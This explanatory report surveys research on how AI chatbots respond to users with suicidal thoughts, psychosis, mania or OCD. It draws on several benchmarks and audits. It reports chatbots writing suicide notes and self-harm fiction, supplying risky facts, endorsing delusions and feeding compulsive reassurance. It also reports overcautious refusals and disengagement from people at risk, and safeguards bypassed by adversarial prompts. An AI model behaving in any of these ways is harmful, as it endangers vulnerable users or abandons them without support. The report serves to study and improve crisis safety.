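A tool could ask a question or two before giving advice that is risky for a minority of users, as the people in Chandra and colleagues' workshops wanted. Doctors similarly ask about a patient's history before recommending a diet. The questions would slow down everyone else, and a user who wants to hide an illness could lie.

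### Distress inside a writing task

People write about suicide for many reasons, and a model that helps with novels, song lyrics and letters will sometimes help with writing about suicide too. This can be dangerous when the character in a story represents the user. The model may treat the request as just a writing task, even though earlier messages suggest that the user is in danger.

In a 2025 test, researchers got ChatGPT to write self-harm poems and suicide notes. According to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, the chatbot also volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time. When a researcher asked for a more graphic version of a post about self-harm, ChatGPT agreed immediately. Offering further help is useful for tasks like writing a cover letter, but here it made the harm worse.

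In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest test of this problem so far. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Transluce wrote profiles for 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and made many of them deliberately difficult. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, exchanging over a million messages. Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and check these behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory, such as helping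 with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

To help make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Transluce could reuse each profile with another model, so it could compare old and new models on the same kind of user.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They were also much more likely than older ones to steer users towards human support, and they reinforced delusions less. Much of the remaining harmful content arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

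Accounts differ on how often models helped with farewell notes. Transluce cites this help as one of the "few remaining instances" in which recent models gave practical help with preparing for death. Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, says that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The finding about fiction is firmer because both accounts describe a general willingness to help with it.

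Axios also reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the story or note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which more often produced the harmful part with no such advice, but a test that only checks for a helpline number would still pass some bad replies. Models may respond this way because developers have trained them more thoroughly to add a caring paragraph than to reconsider the task.

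Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that a friend had shown her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. It included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A real friend's name in a story might prompt a human reader to ask whether the writer is in danger, although it doesn't prove that they are.

These results come from test conversations that averaged about 20 messages, far fewer than a companion app's user might send in a month. The developers Transluce lists do not include Replika or Character.AI. Transluce could reach the older models only through the API, so it could not test them with the safeguards that users had at the time, which may make the improvement look larger than it was. Transluce also depended on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access, but it has published a template of its agreements with them. It has also published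 the transcripts behind its measurements, so others can check the scoring.

With that access, Transluce compared the consumer apps with the API and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This fits Steel and colleagues' result for Gemini. A classifier outside the model can block a great deal, as Meta AI's does, but one strict enough to catch every suspicious story would also block many harmless ones.

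### The cost of stricter filters

Suppose one in 1,000 replies about suicide is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, it would block 90 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. A lower threshold for blocking would catch some of the ten it missed, but it would also block more harmless replies to survivors writing about what happened to them, novelists, bereaved relatives and people who want to talk.

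Some products have made this mistake with questions a worried friend might ask. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 comparison by the research organisation RAND in which Gemini would not give the number of people who die by suicide each year in the United States, and ChatGPT would not list good online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts.

People at greatest risk may also lose the most support when a tool disengages. In another 2025 study that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, mental health professionals assessed six LLMs, and few consistently offered practical support or invited the user to continue. Judd and colleagues found that the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

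A helpline number alone is a poor substitute for the safety plan that clinicians often write with a patient, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis.

Steel and colleagues worry more about tools that allow harm than about tools that refuse too much. They argue that competition corrects excessive caution, because users leave a product that refuses too much for one that doesn't. They see no similar pressure to correct harm, because a company rarely loses a customer over it and often nobody else finds out. The argument is convincing for novelists, who can easily switch to another assistant. It is weaker for people in a crisis, who may stop asking for help if a chatbot turns them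 away, and the company may never learn that they did.

Much of the conflict comes from treating whether to do the task and whether to continue the conversation as one decision. A tool can decline to write a farewell note and still ask the user what has happened. If a story is ambiguous, the tool can ask whether any of it is about the user before going further. Someone in danger may say no, but a novelist can answer in a sentence and carry on writing.

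## Recognising a user in crisis and responding

A support tool can fail a user in crisis without saying anything dangerous if it continues the conversation as though nothing were wrong. To help, it has to notice that the user may be at risk, judge how serious the risk is and write a useful reply. It can fail at any one of these steps even if it does the other two well.

Suppose a user says she has found a new home for her dog and wants help with a farewell letter to her colleagues. She may be planning suicide, or she may be emigrating. A tool that misses the possible warning signs will just edit the letter. One that notices them may still misjudge the danger, and suggest a warm bath when she plans to die that night or an ambulance when she is moving abroad. Even a tool that notices the signs and judges the danger correctly may give her the number of a crisis line in another country.

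A model that can recognise a crisis may also reply as if it can't. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) found this with users who asked for dangerous information without explaining why. LLMs could label such messages as signs of a crisis when asked to, but were prone to give neutral, factual answers when the same messages arrived as ordinary questions.

### Explicit and indirect signs

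When a user writes that they are thinking of ending their life, a classifier can score the sentence without other context, and models are trained on many similar sentences. Indirect signs are harder to detect because each one is ordinary on its own. People rehome dogs and say goodbye to colleagues every day, so the risk becomes apparent only when several such facts are considered together, and they may be far apart in the conversation.

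OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of severe distress, which is odds of about 1 to 666. If people at risk are 20 times as likely as others to write a certain sentence, Bayes' rule raises the odds for someone who writes it to 20 to 666, so only about 3% of those who write it are at risk. If people at risk are 5,000 times as likely to write it, the figure is 88%.

An emergency response to the weaker sign would therefore be wrong 97 times in 100, but ignoring the sign would leave the other three people without help. The sensible reply is to ask the user directly about suicide. Clinical research cited in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that asking does not put the idea into someone's head and may even reduce suicidal thoughts.

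For Mpathic's benchmark, which Axios covered, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the company ran them with six leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where users presented their symptoms as discipline, fitness or healthy eating. Danielle Schlosser, one of Mpathic's founders, partly attributes this to models' tendency to agree with a user's goal. The leading AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults that it can help to fix.

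Context can make a harmless question dangerous, even within a single message. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a summary for the app maker Veisund, describes a published test in which a user said they had just lost their job and then asked for local facts that could have helped them harm themselves. GPT-4o supplied those facts.

### Choosing a threshold

Companies that use a classifier to detect risk have to decide how high a score should trigger a response. This threshold affects both sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

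If 0.15% of one million users were at risk, that would be 1,500 people. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 1,425 of them and miss 75. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About one in eight of its 11,410 flags would be correct, because users who are not at risk far outnumber those who are.

Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other, as it does for filters on replies. The middle row of this table shows the classifier just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures.

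| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People found | People missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 1 in 35 |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 1 in 8 |
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | About 1,000 | Just over half |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 60 more people and adds almost 40,000 false alarms, or about 670 for each extra person found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the response to a flag. A low threshold makes sense if the response is a banner with a phone number, which takes only a moment's attention from a user who doesn't need it. A police visit can do serious harm, so it would need a much higher threshold.

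A second check can improve both figures. In the purpose-built app Ash, a fast classifier flags anything suspicious and a slower LLM reviews the flags (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). Suppose the classifier uses the low threshold, and the LLM keeps 97% of the correct flags and rejects 98% of the wrong ones. Together they would find 1,440 people, miss 60 and wrongly flag about 1,000, which is better than the single classifier at the middle threshold on all three counts. This only works if the LLM can correctly judge cases that the classifier could not.

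### Alarms on the wrong cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for medical questions, in January 2026. Within weeks it reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. OpenAI designed the tool to refer users at high risk of suicide to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested ChatGPT Health with invented cases from 21 medical specialties. They ran each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or gender, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, the crisis alerts appeared more often when patients described no specific method of suicide than when they did. Clinicians take a specific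 plan as a sign of greater danger. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Labmate Online's *Study raises patient safety concerns over ChatGPT Health's emergency advice*.

Moen reports that the crisis banner showed in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, a count that appears to come from this study. Fourteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and a missing banner doesn't prove that the written reply was poor. But a user with a suicide plan probably has the greatest need for the crisis line number.

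*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the data and evaluation company Scale AI, found a similar problem with a filter on another product, which caused one model to return a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which a user grew more agitated, but only 0.8% of those in which a user was planning suicide. Many older safety tests would count every blank reply as a success, because they reward a model for refusing.

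Rein and colleagues also found that models earned 70.0% of the available marks when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was already acting on that plan. Clinicians had written separate marking criteria for each conversation, so replies could differ and still earn similar scores. Even so, models came only slightly closer to the clinicians' standard when a mistake would do the most harm.

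### Recognition without enough help

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help, according to *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME report on then-unpublished research. DistressBench, which appeared the same month, reports the same finding in detail.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of its 718 conversations, most of which have one or three user messages. For each conversation, they also settled on a list of things a good reply should do, usually nine or ten, and gave each a weight. Three LLMs then judged by majority vote which items each reply covered. A reply's score is the weight of those items divided by the total weight.

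The best of 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies edited by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, had access to the criteria. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards getting the user help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% still included some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier turn. Most of these were incomplete or too general, such as advice to seek support that left out the specific service the clinicians wanted. The rest offered no route to human help, which suggests that this happens in about 2% of recognised crises.

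The figure also leaves out conversations in which the model fell short on recognition. Across all models and runs, replies met every recognition criterion in only about 68% of cases. Some of those shortfalls may reflect differences of opinion, because clinicians agreed less about recognition than about anything else. They disagreed about whether a reply has to name the user's distress or can acknowledge it through tone.

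Longer replies scored higher because they had more room to cover the list. The median reply was 320 words across the whole group and 747 words for the top model, which may be more than someone in the middle of a panic will read. A simple adjustment for length moved that model from first place to seventh.

Some omissions also reflect a different idea of a good reply. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed, and asked which was better to send. For 85% of the lost marks, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but did not choose it as the better message. When the missing item was a referral or other practical help, the models defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their written explanations. They may sometimes be right, since a person who is sad about a breakup doesn't always need a helpline, and the researchers leave that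 question to clinicians.

### Six kinds of crisis

Most of these tests concern suicide, but other emergencies need different responses. In a 2025 preprint, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sorted messages into suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. They define self-harm as deliberate injury without intent to die, which people often use to relieve emotional pain. A tool that treats self-harm as a suicide attempt misjudges its severity, though both are dangerous.

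The team collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets and drew 2,046 for testing. They sent each message three times to five LLMs, with no instructions or earlier conversation. Another model rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using guidelines that psychologists and people with experience of mental health problems had written for each kind of crisis.

Every model averaged above 4.5, but 60% of the messages showed no crisis, so the averages mostly reflect easy cases. On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of grok-4-fast's replies and 4.8% of llama-4-scout's got the lowest rating. On messages about suicidal thoughts, that share ranged from 0.35% for gpt-5-nano to 6.4% for grok-4-fast. The worst replies often began with a brief warning and then gave the dangerous information anyway.

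GPT-4o-mini had a milder fault, which was that it often told people in crisis it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. The rating model usually gave such replies a 3. Its ratings were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the small ones.

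Even the experts found some crises hard to identify. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce this disagreement.

### Why the tests disagree

Transluce found that recent models almost never endorse suicide, while other tests report that models fail often or even always. Moen reports that none of the 29 mental health chatbots in a 2025 test met the full standard for responding to a crisis. Both results can be true, because a model can avoid the worst mistakes and still leave out something the standard requires.

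All-or-nothing standards are especially hard to meet. If a reply has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it has about a 35% chance of meeting all ten. In DistressBench, the median model earned 71.4% of the marks but met every criterion in 2.3% of conversations.

The choice of prompts matters as much. Stamatis and colleagues ran the same models through several published tests, repeating each prompt 100 times. This table gives the percentage of unsafe or harmful replies.

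| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Attempts to get round safeguards on suicide over several turns | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A campaign group's prompts about suicide and self-harm | 12 | 44 | 29 | 0.4 |
| The same group's prompts about eating disorders | 18 | 58 | 54 | 8.4 |

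GPT-5.1 looks perfect in the table's top row, but its result in the bottom row is alarming. Developers have had years to train models on plainly unsafe requests, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, wrote prompts that more often get past that training. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both of the group's prompt sets, so a newer version isn't always safer. A result for "ChatGPT" means little without the version, and the tested version is often out of use by the time researchers publish.

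Ash's low numbers come partly from caution. In a further test with 30 questions about suicide, it directly answered none of the ones that clinicians considered high-risk, compared with 33.6% for GPT-5. But it also answered only about 5% of the safest questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year, and 27% of the next safest, which included how to help a suicidal friend. GPT-5 answered 100% and 89% of these, respectively. Ash would rank first in a test that counts only dangerous answers, even though it would probably be the least useful to someone worried about a friend.

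### Simulated users and automated judges

Developers need tests they can repeat for every new model, and clinicians cannot read thousands of conversations each time. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) present an open-source test that automates both the conversations and their assessment. Most of the team work for Spring Health, a mental health care company.

An LLM simulates the user, following one of 100 profiles that clinicians checked. Thirty profiles describe someone at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation, access to care and how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts. The recommended test runs two conversations per profile, each up to 30 turns long. In early versions, the simulated users wrote long, grammatical messages and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the team instructed them to leave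 if the conversation wasn't helping. Many then left in apparent frustration.

A second LLM judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI. Within each area the judge starts with the most serious fault and stops at the first one it finds, which gives developers a specific problem to fix. Each area then gets a rating of best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm.

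In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied whether clinicians would give the same ratings as the LLM judge. They used an earlier version of the test, with ten profiles, to generate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3. Six clinicians took part, and three rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the LLM judge and the clinicians' majority view. The higher score doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician, because the majority view of three people varies less than the view of any one of them.

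In half of the conversations, the judge gave the tool the worst rating for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Indirect signs of crisis call for this question, so omitting it matters more than omitting a phone number.

The judge is less reliable on replies that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. It identified between 77% and 85% of them, depending on which LLM was used. When the clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm, the two ends of the scale. All six worked for Spring Health and trained together on the rating form, so outside clinicians might agree less.

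Clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. How openly a user talked about suicide matched the profile in only 36.5% of ratings, though most mismatches were off by one level. A profile meant to test indirect disclosure may therefore produce a user who talks about suicide too openly, which makes the chatbot's task easier.

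VERA-MH also scores only the text of the reply, so it cannot detect a misplaced banner like ChatGPT Health's. Because the profiles are public, a developer could train a model specifically to do well on them.

### An audit of real conversations

Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, instead checked what had happened to its own users. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them, half from September 2025 and half from December 2025. Every suicidal user they identified had received crisis resources, but in three conversations about self-harm the user had received none. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which has an interest in the result.

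An LLM read every conversation four times and picked out 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of these and shown a banner. Two psychologists reviewed the 344 it had not flagged and found real signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources itself.

The classifier's 80 misses show why it helps to have two independent systems. The classifier caught at most 85% of the risky conversations in this group, even if all 456 of its flags were right. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and explained it to the model. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the model still had the explanation in its context and offered help.

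Three failures in 20,000 is a rate of 0.015%, far below most of the failure rates in the benchmarks. Much of the difference arises because most of the 20,000 real conversations involved no crisis, whereas every test conversation is about one. Slingshot also audited the whole product, but its own benchmark runs used the model without the classifier. The audit's standard was also lenient, because a conversation passed if the user saw any crisis resource, even if the rest of the reply was clumsy. By a similar standard, DistressBench's failure rate of 35.3% falls to about 2%.

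Stamatis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because the psychologists saw only conversations that the LLM had picked out. The audit would have missed any user whose hints were too faint for both the LLM and the classifier. For December, the LLM had to flag a conversation in three of its four readings instead of one, which left out more of the doubtful cases. The audit is good evidence that Ash rarely ignores recognisable danger, but it provides little evidence of how Ash handles the indirect signs that are hardest to recognise in other tests.

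### A hotline number or a conversation

Once a tool has recognised a crisis, it can give a hotline number and stop, or keep talking. The case for stopping is that a crisis line has trained people who can ask questions, judge the danger and send help. An LLM can do none of this reliably, and each further reply could contain a mistake, especially as safeguards weaken in long conversations. A sympathetic chatbot might also keep the user from calling the hotline. A fixed message is also easy to check, which is useful now that some US states require a crisis protocol.

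One reason to continue the conversation is that a user who has told nobody else may take a standard message as proof that talking was a mistake. Another is that suicidal impulses can pass, and a conversation may give them time to do so. Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* sets this second argument against the case for referral. Only two of the six models in its study consistently invited the user to keep talking.

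Judd and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32b tends to withdraw as users disclose more. They had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants put each disclosure into their own words, then marked whether the reply named the risk, showed concern, encouraged the user to reach out, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion. They marked 829 replies in all.

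The study cannot separate the effect of greater risk from that of a longer conversation, because both increased with each turn. It also tested only one model, which is less capable than the leading commercial ones. But whatever the cause, the chatbot becomes less welcoming as the user reveals more.

One of the three failures in Slingshot's audit complicates the case for hotline messages. Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a crisis number in that session, though it had given one a week earlier. The user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away and the app had helped them a great deal. This is one person's comment, published by the company that makes the app, and a different user might have needed the number. Still, under a rule that requires a number every time, this conversation would fail and a bare hotline message would pass.

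Under VERA-MH's standard, a chatbot should ask directly about suicidal thoughts, give a specific crisis service, encourage contact with other people and talk through whatever is stopping the user from seeking help. If the danger is immediate, it should also urge the user to be with someone. A hotline message alone does only one of these things, and repeating it at every turn can do harm even if it was reasonable the first time. A chatbot that keeps talking without pointing to human help also fails the standard.

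A combined reply is the most defensible choice on present evidence, but that evidence is mainly clinicians' judgements about text. None of these studies measured whether users called the number or were safer the next day. A company could measure the first by randomly varying the wording of its referrals and counting how many users then contact a crisis service.

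## Agreement that reinforces harmful beliefs

A reply can harm a user even if it contains nothing a filter would block. Telling someone that they probably locked the front door is normally harmless, but it does harm if they have already asked thirty times that evening. Sycophancy makes such replies more likely. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) cites research that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task.

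In some mental illnesses, a chatbot's agreement can strengthen the thinking or behaviour that keeps the person ill, and the person's next message then invites more agreement. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) name this pattern in the title of their February preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*.

### Reassurance and obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. Suppose a man touches a door handle and fears he has caught HIV. He asks a chatbot, which correctly tells him that this can't happen. His anxiety drops, and the relief makes him more likely to ask again. An hour later he wonders whether a cut on his finger changes the answer, so he returns to the chatbot.

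Each answer is accurate, but together the answers maintain the disorder. Reassurance makes the danger seem smaller and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it, according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*. But the relief is temporary, and the man never learns that nothing bad would have happened if he had not asked.

The best-supported psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, works by breaking this cycle. The patient faces the feared situation, resists the compulsion and learns that the expected disaster doesn't happen. Zaboski and colleagues argue that this learning needs some delay and uncertainty, which other people usually supply without meaning to. A relative, for example, may get tired of the question or admit to not knowing. A chatbot answers immediately and confidently, and the user can regenerate the answer until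 it addresses their exact doubt. No study has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot makes the treatment less effective, and the researchers present their account as a hypothesis.

Some users describe the cycle themselves. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions that involved AI. One user suspected that friends thought the user was getting better, when the user had only started sending obsessive thoughts to ChatGPT instead. Another insisted that ChatGPT's reassurance always got them out of a spiral. Shame may be part of the attraction. The International OCD Foundation (IOCDF, 2026) describes a study in which people seemed more likely to look for reassurance online when they felt ashamed or feared being judged.

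In a discussion case for clinicians from the medical publisher JMIR, a patient named Ashton did not recognise his chatbot use as a compulsion until a therapy session. The chatbot's replies were measured and medically reasonable. The case raises the question of whether checking with the chatbot is harmful regardless of what it replies. If so, more accurate answers won't help.

### Validation and delusions

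A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how a chatbot could strengthen one. A user says that the neighbours are watching him, and the chatbot treats this as reasonable. He feels understood and adds that a parked van is part of the surveillance. The chatbot accepts this too. He becomes more certain, and the chatbot's next reply builds on its earlier agreement.

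Clinicians also want this user to feel understood, but they separate his feelings from his belief. *Lost in Delusion* describes this as non-collusive empathy, in which the clinician acknowledges how the experience feels without agreeing with the delusion, then turns to coping, safety and professional help. A clinician might say that it sounds exhausting to feel watched at home, and ask how he has been sleeping. Telling him bluntly that he is wrong could make him defensive and end the conversation.

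The same separation works for OCD. A good reply to the man's fifth question about the door handle would acknowledge how unpleasant the doubt is and gently decline to settle it. But his first question deserved a straight answer, and some people's neighbours really do spy on them. A tool therefore has to judge what kind of belief it is facing, often from very little information.

### Thirty simulated users

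Weilnhammer and colleagues built an automated test, SIM-VAIL, to find out when chatbots enter these loops. The figures here come from the revised version of their paper, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026.

Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also has one of six aims: to have a belief confirmed, get approval or help for a risky action, get reassurance, become dependent on the chatbot, play down symptoms or glorify them. In one of the 30 resulting profiles, set out in the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a manic user whose friends have warned them about their behaviour invites the chatbot to agree that they are just driven.

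Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each simulated user profile three times with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users had instructions to steer the model towards a failure, so the results show how models respond to pressure rather than how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Another LLM scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. Five were overall concerning behaviour, therapeutic quality, sycophancy, medical advice and stigma. The other eight were how far the model enabled self-harm, supported risky actions, encouraged harm to others, reinforced distorted beliefs, fed reassurance or avoidance, invited dependence, played down symptoms and glorified symptoms.

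Overall scores from Anthropic and OpenAI LLM judges were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.91. Agreement with people was weaker. When 27 doctors rated single exchanges, their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the LLM's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The LLM's ratings therefore matched doctors' ratings about as well as doctors' ratings matched each other. That is a low standard, and none of the ten doctors who stated a specialty was a psychiatrist. The LLM's ratings were closer to those of a psychiatrist on the research team, who rated whole conversations. The doctors rated 80% of the simulated exchanges as broadly plausible or better.

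### Who drew the most risk

Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning behaviour, and those with OCD drew the least. Of the users' six aims, glorifying symptoms, becoming dependent and getting help with risky actions drew the most concerning behaviour, and seeking reassurance drew the least. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same aims got significantly safer replies.

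The low scores for OCD and reassurance may reflect the limits of what the test can detect rather than show that reassurance is harmless. A calm, accurate answer looks harmless to a judge, as it did in Ashton's case, and a ten-turn conversation cannot capture a compulsion that someone repeats every day for months. OCD users did receive more concerning replies when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or asked for help planning their rituals.

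Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude had also played the users and judged the conversations, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's in the main test. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

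Risk usually built up over the conversation and rose fastest with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, and some deteriorated gradually. In others, the replies became concerning soon after the first turn and stayed that way, or became concerning and then recovered.

To see what drove the increase, the team took 482 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concern and changed one message in each. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the model's reply became much safer. When they replaced the concerning reply instead, later replies improved by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over the next five turns. The user's messages and the model's replies therefore both contribute to the loop. A company can change only the model's replies, and correcting a single reply had a modest effect.

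### Whether reducing one risk raises another

The preprint concludes that reducing one kind of harm can make another worse. The journal version says only that improvements "may involve trade-offs". For example, it suggests that a more empathetic chatbot might be less likely to support overtly harmful plans but more likely to encourage dependence.

The claim rests on how the 13 scores varied together. A single factor, running from good therapeutic quality to concerning behaviour, explained 62.4% of the variation. A second factor, which explained another 8.5%, separated conversations with problems such as dependence and reassurance from those with stigma or harm to other people. Conversations can therefore go wrong in different ways. But the large common factor suggests that many of the risks rise and fall together, and neither version reports a fix that lowered one risk and raised another.

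### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. Eighteen people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbot use donated transcripts containing 391,562 messages. The researchers chose 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm.

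To test a different model, the researchers gave it the real conversation up to each user message and had it write the next reply. They discarded that reply and continued with the original transcript, so every model received the same history. An LLM judge, which had matched human labels about 78% of the time in earlier work, decided whether each reply showed the behaviour.

This table gives the percentage of replies that did so. A high figure is bad in every column except the last.

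| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims grand significance | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
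| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

The original chatbot's figures are high partly because the researchers chose conversations that showed these behaviours. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but it endorsed delusions much less often in the replay. Apart from this selection, the replay left out the product's standing instructions and any stored memories, which can make a chatbot more agreeable. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that the test may underestimate the problem in real products. It could also overestimate the problem, because each model had to continue from another chatbot's agreeable replies and might never have reached that point by itself.

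OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, while the newer GPT-5.4 almost never did. But even GPT-5.4 did worse when given more of the conversation. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A model can also avoid agreement and still be unhelpful. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, seldom endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies. A larger Qwen model endorsed delusions about twice as often. In its written reasoning, it often justified these replies by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing, much as other models have treated a suicidal user's story as a writing task.

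Eighteen people are too few to represent everyone who uses a chatbot, and some contributed only three stretches of conversation while one contributed 99. Leaving out any one person did not change the direction of the main comparisons between models. But all 18 had come forward because they had been harmed, so the percentages do not measure how often chatbots endorse delusions in general.

### Distress inside a delusion

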